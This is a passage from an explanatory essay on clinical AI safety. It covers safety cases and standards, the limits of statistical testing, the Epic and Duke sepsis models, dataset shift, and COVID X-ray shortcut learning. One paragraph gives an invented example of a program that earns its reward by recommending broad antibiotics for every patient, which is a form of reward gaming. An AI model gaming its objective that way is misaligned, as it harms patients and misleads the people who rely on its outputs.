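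| Dangerous dose calculated from correct data | Separate program checks the dose against limits | Results on test patients, including unusual ones |
| Pharmacist approves doses without reading them | Occasional planted errors | Share of planted errors that pharmacists catch |

Only the third hazard has anything to do with what happens inside the network.

Safety work continues after installation because changes in patients and laboratory methods can reduce the system's performance. NHS Digital warns that such a decline can be hard to notice, so the hospital and the manufacturer should agree in advance who will watch for it and have a fallback ready. After an incident, investigators can return to the safety case and ask which of its claims was false.

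### What the standards ask for

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to carry out most of these steps. The 2019 edition defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. They must also keep collecting information once the device is on sale. The standard doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so manufacturers must set their own criteria and apply them.

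IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. Its 2010 edition assigns safety functions to levels by how rarely they must fail. For a function that acts only occasionally, level 1 allows between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 failures per use, and level 4 allows between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Higher levels require stricter development methods. The levels are a useful scale for judging a check on a dosing program, although IEC 61508 isn't a medical standard.

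In England, the safety standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use it. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, explain that a manufacturer can reuse one safety case for every customer, while each organisation must assess the risks of its own deployment. Clinical safety officers, who are clinicians trained in digital safety, must carry out these assessments.

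The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they don't adequately address the risks of AI. It also says that health bodies must "have regard to" the standards. Recent changes in the law allow a stricter duty to comply, which could also cover IT suppliers, but that duty will probably come only with revised standards. The public consultation on the revision ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

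None of these standards explains how to argue that a function learned from data is acceptably safe. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) points out that the rules for approving such products were devised for traditional software, whose behaviour is largely rule-based. Engineers at the University of York wrote AMLAS to deal with this problem. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for the part of the argument it should support.

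AMLAS starts with the hazards of the whole system and uses them to set requirements for the machine-learning component. For dose-AI, the hazard of an overdose in someone with weak kidneys might lead to a requirement that no more than 1 dose in 1,000 be dangerous for patients with mildly reduced kidney function. The training and test data must then include enough of these patients. Under AMLAS, developers assess whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. If only 40 of the test patients have reduced kidney function, the developers can't show that they have met the requirement, however good the overall accuracy is.

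### How far testing can go

It would be simpler to skip the analysis and test the software until everyone was satisfied. Suppose the hospital wants to claim that dose-AI gives a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases. If the true rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous dose in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

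$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For a bound of 1 in 100,000, $n$ has to be about 300,000, which would take 150 years at 2,000 first doses a year. If one dangerous dose occurs, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the hospital needs about 470,000 cases.

Two papers from 1993 showed how serious this problem is for aircraft and similar systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, a test of one copy would run for more than a million years on average before the first failure, and a test of 10,000 copies would run for 114 years.

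Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failing should believe that it will last a further $t$ hours with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this is one half. If we count cases instead of hours, even 300,000 cases without a dangerous dose would leave an even chance of a dangerous dose in the next 300,000.

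A dosing program is easier to test than a flight controller, which may receive ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a month, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing might be enough for the same very strict target. A computer could run dose-AI on 300,000 stored cases overnight. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers also have to determine whether each answer is correct. If a pharmacist needed five minutes to check each dose, checking all 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work.

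Other evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed, but less than one might hope. An engineer who has loaded a beam with twice its intended weight can infer that it will bear the intended weight. This kind of inference doesn't work for software, because particular combinations of inputs cause its failures. If dose-AI gives the right dose to a very ill patient, it may still give the wrong one to a healthier patient. A good development method is also only modest evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of its $n$ previous uses, and one started with no view about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After eight successes, the next product still has a 10% chance of falling short.

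Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could yet validate extremely high reliability in systems that rely on complex software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the edition of IEC 61508 published 17 years later still recommended statistical testing, while recognising that it is very difficult to demonstrate such reliability this way. Medicine often doesn't need reliability that high. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce risk, because human surgeons fail fairly often. But a hospital that wants to claim a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure needs other evidence besides a test record.

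### A dosing model with a limit check

The third row of the table suggests another way to reach that figure. Dose-AI gives a dangerous dose in 1 of 1,000 cases. A separate program compares each dose with limits calculated from the patient's weight and kidney function, and it misses 1 dangerous dose in 100. On IEC 61508's scale, this only just fails to reach level 2. If the two programs fail independently, a dangerous dose gets past both in

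$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

of cases. The test is also much cheaper. Engineers can feed the check 300 deliberately dangerous doses, and if it catches them all, the 3/n rule puts its miss rate below 1%. Ten thousand patient records would give a fair estimate of dose-AI's own rate.

Unfortunately, both programs take the patient's weight from the same record. If it's wrong, dose-AI may calculate an overdose and the check may find it perfectly normal for a patient of that weight. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose that a tenth of the dangerous doses come from faults that defeat both programs. The overall rate is then

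$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \left(0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{100}\right) \approx \frac{1}{9{,}000}$$

This is about 11 times the earlier figure. Making the check perfect on all the other doses would improve it only to 1 in 10,000. The hospital would do better to have a nurse weigh the patient and enter the weight separately into the check.

Shared failures are common even among programs written by different people. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed on 0.07% of them on average. They failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same could happen with patients. A common blood test makes the kidneys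 of someone with very little muscle look healthier than they are, which could mislead both dose-AI and its check. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence that different versions together can be expected to do somewhat better than one, but no agreement about how much better.

It's also hard to find out whether the shared fraction is a tenth or a hundredth. The 300 planted overdoses can't settle this, because they were invented by testers rather than caused by a faulty record. To show that the check misses fewer than 1% of dose-AI's own dangerous doses, the hospital would have to see it catch about 300 of them in a row. Dose-AI produces one in every 1,000 cases, so that would take about 300,000 cases, as many as before. Butler and Finelli found the same problem when they analyzed redundant programs. A second layer usually makes patients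 safer, but the hospital may be unable to show by how much. It can at least look for shared causes by asking where each program gets its data, which requires knowledge of the day unit rather than of the network.

A check can also stop good doses. If it wrongly stops 2% of them, pharmacists will see about 20 false stops for every real one. Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, warn that too many requests for human review lead to alarm fatigue. A pharmacist who has overridden the last 20 stops may well override the next, and the hospital then has one fewer layer of protection than it claimed in its safety case.

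### A published case: the AI Clinician

Researchers have applied AMLAS to a prototype sepsis system, the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It learned from intensive care records by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program looks for the decisions that lead to the most reward. In this case, the reward was for patients who were still alive after 90 days. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital and that doctors still disagree about how to balance fluids against vasopressors.

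Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, therefore couldn't define the right dose and measure how often the system recommended it, so they asked expert clinicians to describe obviously dangerous decisions and settled on four. They then counted in the records how often doctors had made these decisions.

| Dangerous decision | Occasions when it could arise | How often doctors made it |
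|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure, maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid, no fluid given | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid, maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The original AI Clinician made fewer of these decisions than the doctors, although for the third kind the difference was not statistically significant. The team then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for every dangerous decision, a figure they found by trial and error. Across 984,269 data points, the doctors had made 21,489 dangerous decisions. The original model recommended 20,079, and the retrained one 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors. (The doctors' counts for the separate decisions add up to exactly 1,000 more than their total. Some decisions may count twice,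 or one figure may be a slip.)

This example illustrates the method well because it turns a vague worry about bad advice into four countable hazards. The 12% reduction is more limited as evidence of safety. The team counted dangerous decisions in the training data, so the reduction shows mainly that the penalty had some effect on the model's recommendations for the records it had learned from, not how the model would treat new patients. In 1.9% of cases, the retrained model still recommended a decision that experts had called obviously dangerous. Since the hazard definitions rely on recorded values such as blood pressure, a simple rule outside the model could withhold all of these recommendations and leave the decision to the doctor.

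The hazards are also open to dispute. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of hazards may appear arbitrary and that there's no clear threshold for low blood pressure. Some of the doctors' "unsafe" decisions were probably deliberate, since doctors may raise a patient's blood pressure after certain brain haemorrhages. Despite efforts to exclude them, the data may still include some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had chosen not to treat. The team didn't assess whether patients did worse after the "unsafe" decisions. They left other hazards, such as giving fluids rapidly to a patient with heart failure, for later versions.

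They also left out AMLAS's work on data management and field testing, and they call their approach necessary but not sufficient. It is part of a safety case, and a hospital would need to know much more before using the system, especially how doctors respond to its advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested a sepsis treatment model on difficult cases, where its advice tended to be worse than the doctors' own choices, although those were also suboptimal most of the time. The study compared doctors' choices with the treatments the model had mentioned, because advice can influence doctors even when they don't fully accept it. It concludes that tests on past records may not fully capture a system's effect on care.

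### Investigating an error nobody can trace

Benjamin Lang objects in *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap* that opacity blocks the investigation of errors. If nobody can trace how an algorithm produced a harmful output, investigators may be unable to say what went wrong, who should be held accountable or how to prevent it next time. The case of the woman on a beta-blocker, whose sepsis the software missed, shows why this is worrying.

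Engineers can answer that an investigation should cover the whole system. Suppose a patient receives five times the right dose, and the hospital has kept the inputs, the version of the model and the log of the limit check. Investigators run the same version on the same inputs and get the same dose. They then change one input at a time and find that the dose becomes normal when they correct the patient's weight. In the log, they see that the limit check used the same wrong weight. They now know what to repair, without having had to interpret any of the network's parameters. Nobody could rerun a doctor's decision like this. When Festor and colleagues found that doctors had often left low blood pressure untreated, they could only suggest reasons, such as that the patients otherwise seemed fairly well.

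This answer works when the cause lies in the data, the software around the model or the way people use it. It's less convincing when all the inputs were correct and the dose was still five times too high. Investigators could find by experiment that this happens to patients who weigh under 45 kg and have low sodium, and they could stop the program from proposing doses for them. In an ordinary program, they could also find the faulty line and work out every case it affects, whereas with a network they learn only about the combinations they try.

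Neural networks are also harder to repair. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and that a long run without failures seems to be the only way to be confident it hasn't. Retraining can change every parameter in a network at once, so most of the old test record no longer applies. Lang is therefore right about an important class of errors. The engineers' position is stronger on accountability, because a proper safety case records who accepted which risk and on what evidence. If the hospital knew that both programs relied on the same weight field and went ahead anyway, it can't blame the network's opacity.

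### Weaknesses of safety cases

People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they can easily collect favourable evidence and overlook the rest. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for about 30 years must be safe, and so looked less carefully for hazards. A hospital could reduce the bias by giving someone the job of arguing that dose-AI is unsafe, and enough time to do it properly.

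There is also little direct evidence that safety cases prevent harm, and many organisations don't produce them. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England. Of the digital tools in use for which they obtained assurance data, 17.3% had safety documents under both DCB standards and 70.1% had none. The figures cover all kinds of digital tools, so they don't show how hospitals treat AI in particular. They also don't measure the quality of the documents, and a tool can be safe without them. Still, a method that hospitals mostly skip can't protect many patients, and it would be unfair to compare safety cases as textbooks describe them with reliabilism as hospitals would practise it.

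The lack of a clear specification for learned functions also weakens safety cases. Winkler and colleagues distinguish between what designers want a system to do, what they specify and what it actually does. In one of their invented examples, developers reward a program for recommending antibiotics that cover whatever bacteria a patient has. The program then recommends broad treatment for everybody, which earns the reward but isn't what doctors want. Festor and colleagues avoided specifying good treatment by listing some bad decisions instead, but such a list is never complete. NHS Digital adds that some requirements, such as that users should trust a model or be able to interpret it, are hard to define because people mean different things by "trust" and "interpret".

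The most awkward problem for anyone hoping to get beyond reliability is that a safety case may rest on the same test data as an argument from reliability. In the safety case for dose-AI, the evidence about doses calculated from correct data is the model's performance on test patients, the same evidence Durán and Jongsma would cite. A long document can also make one piece of evidence look like several. Suppose claims about accuracy, kidney disease and old age all depend on the same 1,000 test records, and the pharmacists who judged those doses overlooked an interaction with another drug. All three claims would then fail together, as dose-AI and its check did when the weight was wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complain that people often combine different sources of evidence informally and unconvincingly. They calculate that even a good history and a long test without failures, properly combined,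 don't raise confidence dramatically.

### Whether this replaces justified belief

A hospital that accepts a safety case believes that dose-AI is acceptably safe in the day unit, and it needs good grounds for that belief. The engineers' approach therefore still requires epistemic justification, but for a claim about a whole system. It also requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which evidence alone cannot settle.

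For the hospital's decision, this is a fuller justification than the reliabilists offered. A list of hazards helps to fill the gaps in Durán and Jongsma's reliability indicators and to rank them. The planted errors matter because pharmacists may stop reading the doses, and if the hospital has no evidence about that hazard, the gap is visible in the table. A good safety case also lets others inspect its grounds. A doctor like Dr Brandt, who has read nothing about the software, can then rely on colleagues who have examined the argument, much as he relies on the people who maintain the ventilators.

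A safety case is less help to a doctor who wants to know what to believe about one patient. For the sepsis alert, it could establish that false alarms do little harm and that staff still look for sepsis when no alert appears. Dr Adeyemi would then have good reason to work on a ward that uses the alert, but she would still need the test figures and calibration to judge whether the woman's risk is really about 31%. A system can also be acceptably safe without doing patients any good. For example, an alert that never fired would harm few people on a ward where nobody relied on it.

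## Whether measured accuracy carries over to another hospital and another patient

The sepsis alert earned its test figures on records from the hospital that also supplied its training data. Suppose a small surgical hospital now buys it. Most patients there come for planned operations, and only 2% develop sepsis, compared with 6% where the developers tested the alert. Even if the alert still catches 80% of septic patients and still leaves 90% of the others alone, the share of correct alarms falls from about 34% to

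$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.02}{0.80 \times 0.02 + 0.10 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.016}{0.114} \approx 0.14$$

Six alarms in seven are now false, although nobody has touched the software.

Dataset shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it is later used on. Reliabilists need to know how common and how damaging this shift is, because doctors use models on patients who were not in the test data. The guarantees of learning theory don't cover dataset shift, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, so researchers have to study its frequency and effects by experiment.

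### Why sensitivity and specificity change too

The calculation for the surgical hospital was optimistic, because it kept sensitivity and specificity fixed. Both are averages over different kinds of patients. Suppose the alert catches 95% of patients who arrive with an infection that turns into sepsis, but only 50% of those who develop sepsis after an operation. Its sensitivity is 80% if two-thirds of septic patients arrived infected, but 65% if only a third did, even though it catches the same percentage of each group.

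Accuracy also depends on equipment and routines. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred images. In clinics, many photographs were blurry, dark or off centre, and the system did much worse on them or couldn't read them at all, which made it a burden to the nurses. The sepsis alert could also be less accurate in a hospital where nurses take temperatures less often, because its evening reading would be older.

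Hospitals also define sepsis differently, and the definition affects measured accuracy even when the patients and alarms are the same. Suppose clinicians relabel the 10,000 test records and count only the 300 most severe of the 600 cases as sepsis. The alert caught 285 of these, so its sensitivity rises to 95%, but its PPV falls from 34% to 20% because 195 previously correct alarms now count as false.

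A model's measured accuracy can depend on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored one model on 198,494 hospital encounters in the Mass General Brigham system under three established definitions. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of encounters under the definition most common in research and in 1.2% under the one used for US hospital quality reports. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which measures how well the model ranks septic patients above others, ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition, and a vendor could honestly advertise any of these figures.

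### The Epic sepsis model in 2021

The best-known failure of a sepsis alert involved a model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to a large share of US hospitals. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined its scores for 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model raised alerts for 6,971 patients (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the patients it flagged had sepsis that doctors hadn't already treated in good time.

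The Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.63 in the Michigan study. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed much of the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to official ones and excluded scores from after the clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical value. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

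The timing matters because a model can score well by using signs that the doctor is already worried. Wong and Singh were also on the team behind *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which reports that Epic's original model used antibiotics as a predictor, which may have contributed to its poor performance. An alarm that goes off after the doctor has ordered antibiotics may be accurate, but it is of no use to the doctor.

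This episode is weaker evidence against neural networks than people sometimes suppose, because Epic's original model was a penalised logistic regression, a kind of formula a person could in principle read. It was a black box mainly because it was proprietary. The episode raises more doubt about one of Durán and Jongsma's reliability indicators, the history of implementations. Installation in hundreds of hospitals is evidence of reliability only if somebody measures the results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that when researchers measured them elsewhere, the AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than tossing a coin, to 0.83.

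### X-ray models that recognised the source of the picture

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see what they learned. Their 408 positive images came from scientific articles and websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, therefore perfectly separated the positive images from the negative ones. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), his computer science department, that a system trained on such data can learn to recognise the datasets without learning to recognise any disease.

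Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings. The networks did well on held-out images from the same two collections, then lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. A confidence interval calculated from the held-out images could have been very narrow and correct, but only as an estimate of how well the networks distinguished one collection from the other.

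DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the loss. It remained when they tried simpler models, including a logistic regression on features that a network had extracted, and when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They then used heatmaps to look for suspicious regions and edited the images to test them. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the positive image's marker and fell for the other. These changes were larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the two collections had stood differently.

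Their most troubling result for anyone who relies on outside tests is that some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. The networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets. If more men than women were infected in both places, a network could keep part of its accuracy in a new hospital without detecting any disease. A reliabilist might reply that a predictor that works everywhere is a good one, and for some purposes that's true. Sepsis models, for example, use age. But a doctor who has already considered the patient's sex, and who believes the network's output is evidence from the lungs, will count sex twice.

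These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that it was safe to assume clinical use was rare or nonexistent, although several hospitals had installed at least one of them, perhaps only for research. Better data also help models avoid shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each look for one kind of shortcut in a collection of X-rays. In tests with these programs, differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three collections could still contain other shortcuts that nobody has thought to look for.

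### What more recent validations found

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. In the 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it. For each system, they found the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of septic patients.

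| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This is a large improvement. The old model's AUROC at the same four systems was between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one did better on every measure. But the same threshold performed differently at different systems. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its septic patients. The table also shows why adjusting for prevalence isn't enough. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a larger share of MetroHealth's alerts were correct because the model's specificity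 was much higher there. Wong and colleagues think the model is probably better at detecting sepsis that begins outside hospital, in which case patient mix would partly explain the difference.

The figures exclude patients who became septic in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't give dependable scores that early without one. At Michigan, they were 30% of all septic patients. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%. Whether an alert could have helped patients who were already septic within an hour of arriving is a separate question.

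Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model from Duke University, is the clearest success. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 past encounters at four emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health, and found an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960. The network carried over to new sites much better than Epic's old regression did at Michigan. The patients and definitions differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two models, but it does count against the idea that opaque models can't work at new hospitals. Results this good are still uncommon, according to *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review that calls transportability the main obstacle for sepsis models.

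The evidence supports a modest version of reliabilism. Some opaque models keep their accuracy in new hospitals, and a good result in one hospital is a reason to try a model in another, but not a good enough reason to believe its scores there before anyone has checked them. Local adjustment complicates the record further, because each adjusted copy is a slightly different function. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version of its sepsis model, though they share a method of building a model more than a single tested model.

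### What a hospital can check for itself

The surgical hospital could begin by running the alert silently, hiding the scores from staff and comparing them with what happens to patients. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's new model this way before deciding whether to use it. A silent test measures accuracy on local patients before the alert affects their care, but a small hospital would need a long time to get a precise result. Among 1,000 admissions it would expect 20 septic patients, and if the alert caught 16 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 56% to 94%. To know the sensitivity to within five percentage points, the hospital would need about 250 septic patients, or over 12,000 admissions. It would also need other evidence, such as randomised trials, to learn whether patients do better with the alert.

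Suppose the silent test shows that the scores are too high. Recalibration converts them to better probabilities. If septic patients at the surgical hospital look like septic patients elsewhere, and so do the patients without sepsis, only the prevalence has changed, and the correction is simple. With $p$ for the old risk, $p'$ for the new one, and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for the old and new prevalence,

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

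The correction lowers a score of 31% to about 13%, which is below the alert threshold of 15%. But the hospital might have less sepsis because fewer of its patients have worrying measurements, while those who do have them run the same risk as anywhere else. In that case 31% was already right, and the correction would make it wrong. Checking calibration on local patients would show which explanation is true. This kind of recalibration doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients, so it couldn't have raised an AUROC of 0.63. To improve the ranking, a hospital would have to retrain the model on its own records, which *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* suggests may help, and then test the result as a new model.

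Subgroup analysis can show whether a model with good average accuracy works badly for some patients. It can reveal large differences in large groups, but results for small groups can be meaningless. Dutta and colleagues' data include 1,397 obstetric admissions, only one of which involved sepsis by the definition used for public health surveillance. The AUROC for this group was 0.04, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.05. The interval looks precise because it was calculated by resampling the same patients, and every resample that contained a septic patient contained the same woman. By the research definition there was also one case, and the AUROC was 0.80. Neither figure is much evidence of how the model would perform for other obstetric patients with sepsis.

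Subgroup analysis also can't detect a fault in the labels if it uses the same labels. Hunter and Holmes describe an algorithm that screened about 200 million people a year in the United States to find those who would benefit from extra care. It predicted health costs as a stand-in for need. At a given level of spending, Black patients had more illnesses than white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. If its owners had compared predicted with actual costs in each group, they could have found nothing wrong. To find the fault, they had to compare its predictions with a better measure of illness.

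After installation, the hospital should watch for drift, a gradual change in the patients, the data or the model's accuracy. Dutta and colleagues tracked their model weekly from March to August 2024 and found none. That is encouraging, since the training data were already more than nine months old when the study began, but six months is short. Small hospitals will also find it hard to distinguish drift from chance. With 20 septic patients a month, the alert should catch about 16, but even an alert that hasn't changed would catch 14 or fewer about one month in five.

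An effective alert also distorts the data used to monitor it. Suppose that antibiotics given after correct alerts prevent sepsis in 100 of the 480 patients it would have caught. Those 100 alerts are now recorded as false alarms, which leaves 380 correct alarms and 1,040 false ones. The measured PPV drops from 34% to 27% because the alert is working. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* warns of such feedback loops with Sepsis Watch, and says that anyone retraining the model must account for them. The distortion can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Many definitions of sepsis require that doctors have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2026 study and know of no standard solution. Sepsis rates hadn't risen after the new model arrived,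 which suggests that the effect was small.

None of these checks requires anyone to understand the model, though understanding would help. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity is a problem partly because it can make generalisation harder to ensure, and he favours models that are interpretable by design. Epic's old model partly supports his argument. A doctor who saw that it gave a large weight to antibiotic orders could have predicted that the alert would often come too late. But a list of the inputs would have raised the same suspicion, and she would still have needed data to find out how much it mattered.

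### From the group to the patient

Suppose the original hospital has done all this and the alert still performs as it did in the test. Dr Adeyemi's patient, the 71-year-old woman with no fever, belongs to many groups, and the alert's measured accuracy differs from one to another.

Dutta and colleagues found that, by the research definition, the AUROC was 0.89 overall and 0.90 for women, but 0.84 for patients admitted after planned surgery and 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. The overall figure is higher than the last two, probably because two-thirds of the encounters were with people who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis. The model can easily rank a septic inpatient above someone with a sprained wrist. A doctor on a surgical ward never has to make that comparison, so the overall figure overstates how well the model distinguishes among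 her patients.

Good calibration doesn't solve the problem either. If 62 of 200 patients with scores of 31% develop sepsis, the score looks perfect. But if 100 of them have just had bowel surgery, and 15 of those develop sepsis compared with 47 of the others, 31% is wrong for both groups. Such a difference is medically plausible, because an operation can raise the heart rate and the white cell count without any infection. Adeyemi should therefore lower her estimate for this woman. Medical knowledge helps her decide which groups matter. She would have no medical reason to expect a difference between patients admitted on Mondays and Tuesdays, so she could ignore one unless it was large and kept recurring.

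For small groups, statisticians often combine the group's own record with the average. The invented test set had 40 alerts for patients without fever who had just had bowel surgery, and 6 of them were correct. One simple estimate adds $k$ imaginary patients who have the average rate of 34%:

$$\frac{6 + 0.34k}{40 + k}$$

With $k$ at 20, the estimate is 21%. That group includes 9 alerts for women over 70, of which 2 were correct. The same method gives 30% for them, close to the average again because nine patients are so little evidence. The choice of $k$ depends on how much such groups usually differ, which a hospital can estimate if it has many groups to compare. The method therefore gives a sensible number for this woman only if she resembles other people in the ways that matter.

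Grote and colleagues report a reliabilist response from Stefan Buijsman, who proposes that an output needs to be reliable only among cases similar enough to the actual one. This seems a better standard than overall accuracy, and it explains why a doctor who never treats children shouldn't worry that the alert fails in them. Someone still has to decide which cases count as similar, but the same difficulty affects drug trials and a doctor's own experience, so it isn't a special reason to reject black boxes.

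### Language models

Some hospitals now use large language models, programs that generate text, for tasks such as writing notes. Test results for these models are harder to interpret than those for the sepsis alert, which takes 50 numbers and returns one. A language model might answer a doctor's question with a page of ten claims, nine of them right and one dangerous, so testers must first decide what counts as an error.

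A model's answer may also depend on how the doctor words the question. Suppose a model answers correctly in 900 of 1,000 test cases when doctors ask "Could this be sepsis?" and also in 900 when they ask "What is the likeliest diagnosis?". It could still get 60 cases right only with the first question and another 60 right only with the second. The 90% accuracy therefore applies to the model when it is asked in a particular way, and doctors on a busy ward will ask in ways nobody tested. This is a version of the generality problem, and it gets worse if the vendor replaces the model every few months.

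Hunter and Holmes advise extra caution with these models in health care. They point out that developers train them on vast amounts of undocumented data, with broad aims, whereas a diagnostic classifier learns one task from labelled cases. If the training data included a hospital's test questions, the results would look too good, and the hospital may be unable to tell. It could avoid some of these problems by settling on one version, task and prompt wording, and testing that combination on its own recent cases. It will have to test again when the vendor withdraws that version.

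## Whether explanations of a model's output add grounds for trust

So far, Dr Adeyemi has had only a number to judge by. Suppose the vendor adds a panel to the sepsis alert that lists a raised lactate and a fast heart rate as the main reasons for the woman's score of 31%. Dr Adeyemi can now discuss the score with a colleague. Whether she also has more reason to believe it depends on how the software produced the list.

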